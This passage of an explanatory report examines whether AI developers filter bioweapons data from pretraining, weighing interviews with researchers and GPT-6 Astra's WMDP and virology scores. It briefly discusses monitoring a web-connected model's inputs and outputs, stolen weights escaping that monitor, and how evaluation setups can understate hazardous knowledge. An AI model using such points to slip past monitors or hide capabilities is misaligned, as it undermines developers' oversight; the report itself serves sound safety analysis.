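Stella Biderman, executive director of the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, worked on *Deep Ignorance* with O'Brien and Casper. In August 2025, Goldman asked her about private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). She said, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

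Biderman's answer is better supported on whether companies could filter their data than on whether they do. She knows they could, because her own team had just done it with far less money. She acknowledges that she is an outsider on whether they do, and she could point only to OpenAI's hints about its filters for GPT-4o and gpt-oss. She also rejects the idea that training data is too vast for anyone to know what is in it, and Goldman reports that she wanted to show publicly that this is wrong.

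Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has since given an account from the inside. In a post on X, he wrote that the company had looked into filtering pretraining data for chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit. Some of what he wrote reports results:

- Removing only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had relatively small effects on what the models could do.
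- Broader filtering had mixed results.
- Anthropic also tried to filter data related to models doing their own research with tools, but didn't find that this gave enough assurance against misuse.

Wei expects that a filter strong enough to make a model unhelpful for weapons work would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. He also expects filtering to matter less as models look up more information online. Both predictions are plausible, but he gives no figures for them or for the results, so outsiders can't judge how close Anthropic came to a filter worth using.

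Wei's account may be consistent with Anthropic's other statements. His "relatively small effects" resemble the "somewhat hampered" capabilities in its February 2026 report, and both fit a narrow filter backed up by deployment classifiers. The 2025 experiment might also fit, because the one-third reduction that Chen and colleagues reported was 2.9 points, which someone who cared about the raw score could call small. Wei doesn't say which experiments he means.

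O'Brien, replying in a personal capacity, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before drawing conclusions from it. He asked how much ordinary biology the models had lost, whether Anthropic had used a simple list of terms or several stages of filtering, and whether it had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the documents it removed. In his own project, replacing removed documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic didn't do this, it may have overestimated how much a broad filter damages that knowledge.

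O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid losing scientific usefulness. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and release it to nearly everyone. It could then train a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered users such as biologists. This would work best if few customers need the dangerous details, which O'Brien can't determine from outside. The developer would also have to maintain two models and guard the copy's weights especially well.

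The hardest objection to answer is that a model with web access could find a paper on a dangerous technique even if a filter had removed every trace of it from the training data. The developer would therefore need to monitor what the model reads and writes, and if that monitor works, the filter seems to add nothing. A filter would still help if the weights were stolen, because the monitor wouldn't run on them, although a thief who connected the model to the web would recover some of the missing knowledge.

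O'Brien and Biderman know what is feasible, and Wei knows something about what one company tried, but none of them has said what OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI removed from a particular model.

### What Astra's test scores rule out

A filter is meant to change what a model knows, so the model's test scores should provide some evidence about the filter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, working normally, correctly answered 84.8% of a set of WMDP questions. It scored 55.78% on virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, while human experts averaged 22.1%.

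Even after correcting for guessing, Astra's WMDP score is about 80%. The score might include WMDP's many cybersecurity questions, but they can't account for all of it. If OpenAI used the full published test, Astra got about 558 questions wrong. Even if all of them were biology questions, it still answered 56% of the biology questions correctly, more than it could get by always choosing the longest answer.

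The virology result is in some ways more impressive. Astra scored two and a half times as high as the experts. Their average is below the 25% that guessing would earn on a four-option test, so the questions must have a harder format.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a filter removed most of Astra's knowledge in this area. They are almost no evidence about whether OpenAI used a narrow filter. Some invented probabilities show why:

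| Possibility | Before seeing the WMDP score | Chance of such a high score | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad filter, meant to remove most such knowledge | 20% | 5% | 1.4% |
| A narrow filter | 40% | 90% | 49.3% |
| No weapons filter | 40% | 90% | 49.3% |

A broad filter becomes very unlikely because a model trained with one would rarely score this high. The score is equally probable with a narrow filter or no filter, so those two remain equally likely. The exact numbers don't matter much. Even if a model with a broad filter had a 30% chance of scoring this high, the probability of a broad filter would still fall from 20% to about 8%.

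Other models can also score high even when their training data was filtered. OpenAI said it had filtered weapons data for GPT-4.5, which did about as well on WMDP's biology questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which was probably also trained on filtered data, beat the experts on virology too.

### How a filtered model can still score well

The simplest explanation, as with GPT-4.5, is that a narrow filter removes little of what WMDP covers. It probably removes little practical virology either. Working out why a cell culture died is an ordinary part of vaccine research, and a developer that wants to sell its model to vaccine researchers will keep papers about it.

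A model may also learn the missing material from science that the filter allows. Suppose a developer removes every paper on how a dangerous virus enters human cells. Gene therapy uses modified viruses to carry DNA into cells, and textbooks on it explain many of the same mechanisms. A model trained on those textbooks could still answer many questions about the dangerous virus. Later stages of training can also add biology.

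Reasoning can fill some of the remaining gaps. Astra produces a long chain of thought before it answers, which it can use to eliminate options on a multiple-choice test. But a model that always narrowed four options to two and then guessed would score only 50%. To reach 85%, it would need to eliminate every wrong option on 70% of the questions and narrow the other 30% to two options, which requires already understanding a great deal of biology.

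These explanations have different consequences for safety. If the filter was narrow, the model may lack the most dangerous details, and neither test would show it. If the model relearned or inferred what the filter was meant to remove, the filter failed at its purpose. A developer could truthfully write "we filtered CBRN data" in both cases.

### Why a low score wouldn't prove filtering

If Astra had scored 30% on WMDP, a filter would have been only one possible explanation for the low score. The model might also have refused to answer, the developer might have used unlearning, or the model might have been weak, like the unfiltered one in Anthropic's experiment.

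A model can also lack biology knowledge by accident. If scientific publishers block a company's crawler or keep their papers behind a paywall, those papers never reach the corpus. A text-quality filter might throw out badly scanned journal articles because they look like gibberish. The resulting model would know less virology, but its developer couldn't fairly claim to have filtered out weapons data.

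The way a developer runs the test can also lower the score. A model may know an answer but give it in a form that the grading software doesn't recognize, or reach its output limit before it finishes reasoning. Developers have less reason to look for such mistakes when a low score on weapons knowledge makes the model seem safe than when a mathematics score is surprisingly low.

The pattern most suggestive of filtering would be a gap between scores in neighboring subjects. Suppose a model scored 90% on university biology but close to 25% on WMDP's biology questions, and answered every question without refusing. A generally weak model, a lack of journals in the training data, or careless testing would normally lower both scores, so none of these could easily explain the gap. Either a pretraining filter or unlearning could. To tell which, an outsider would need to test the model straight after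 pretraining, and developers of closed models don't normally release that version.
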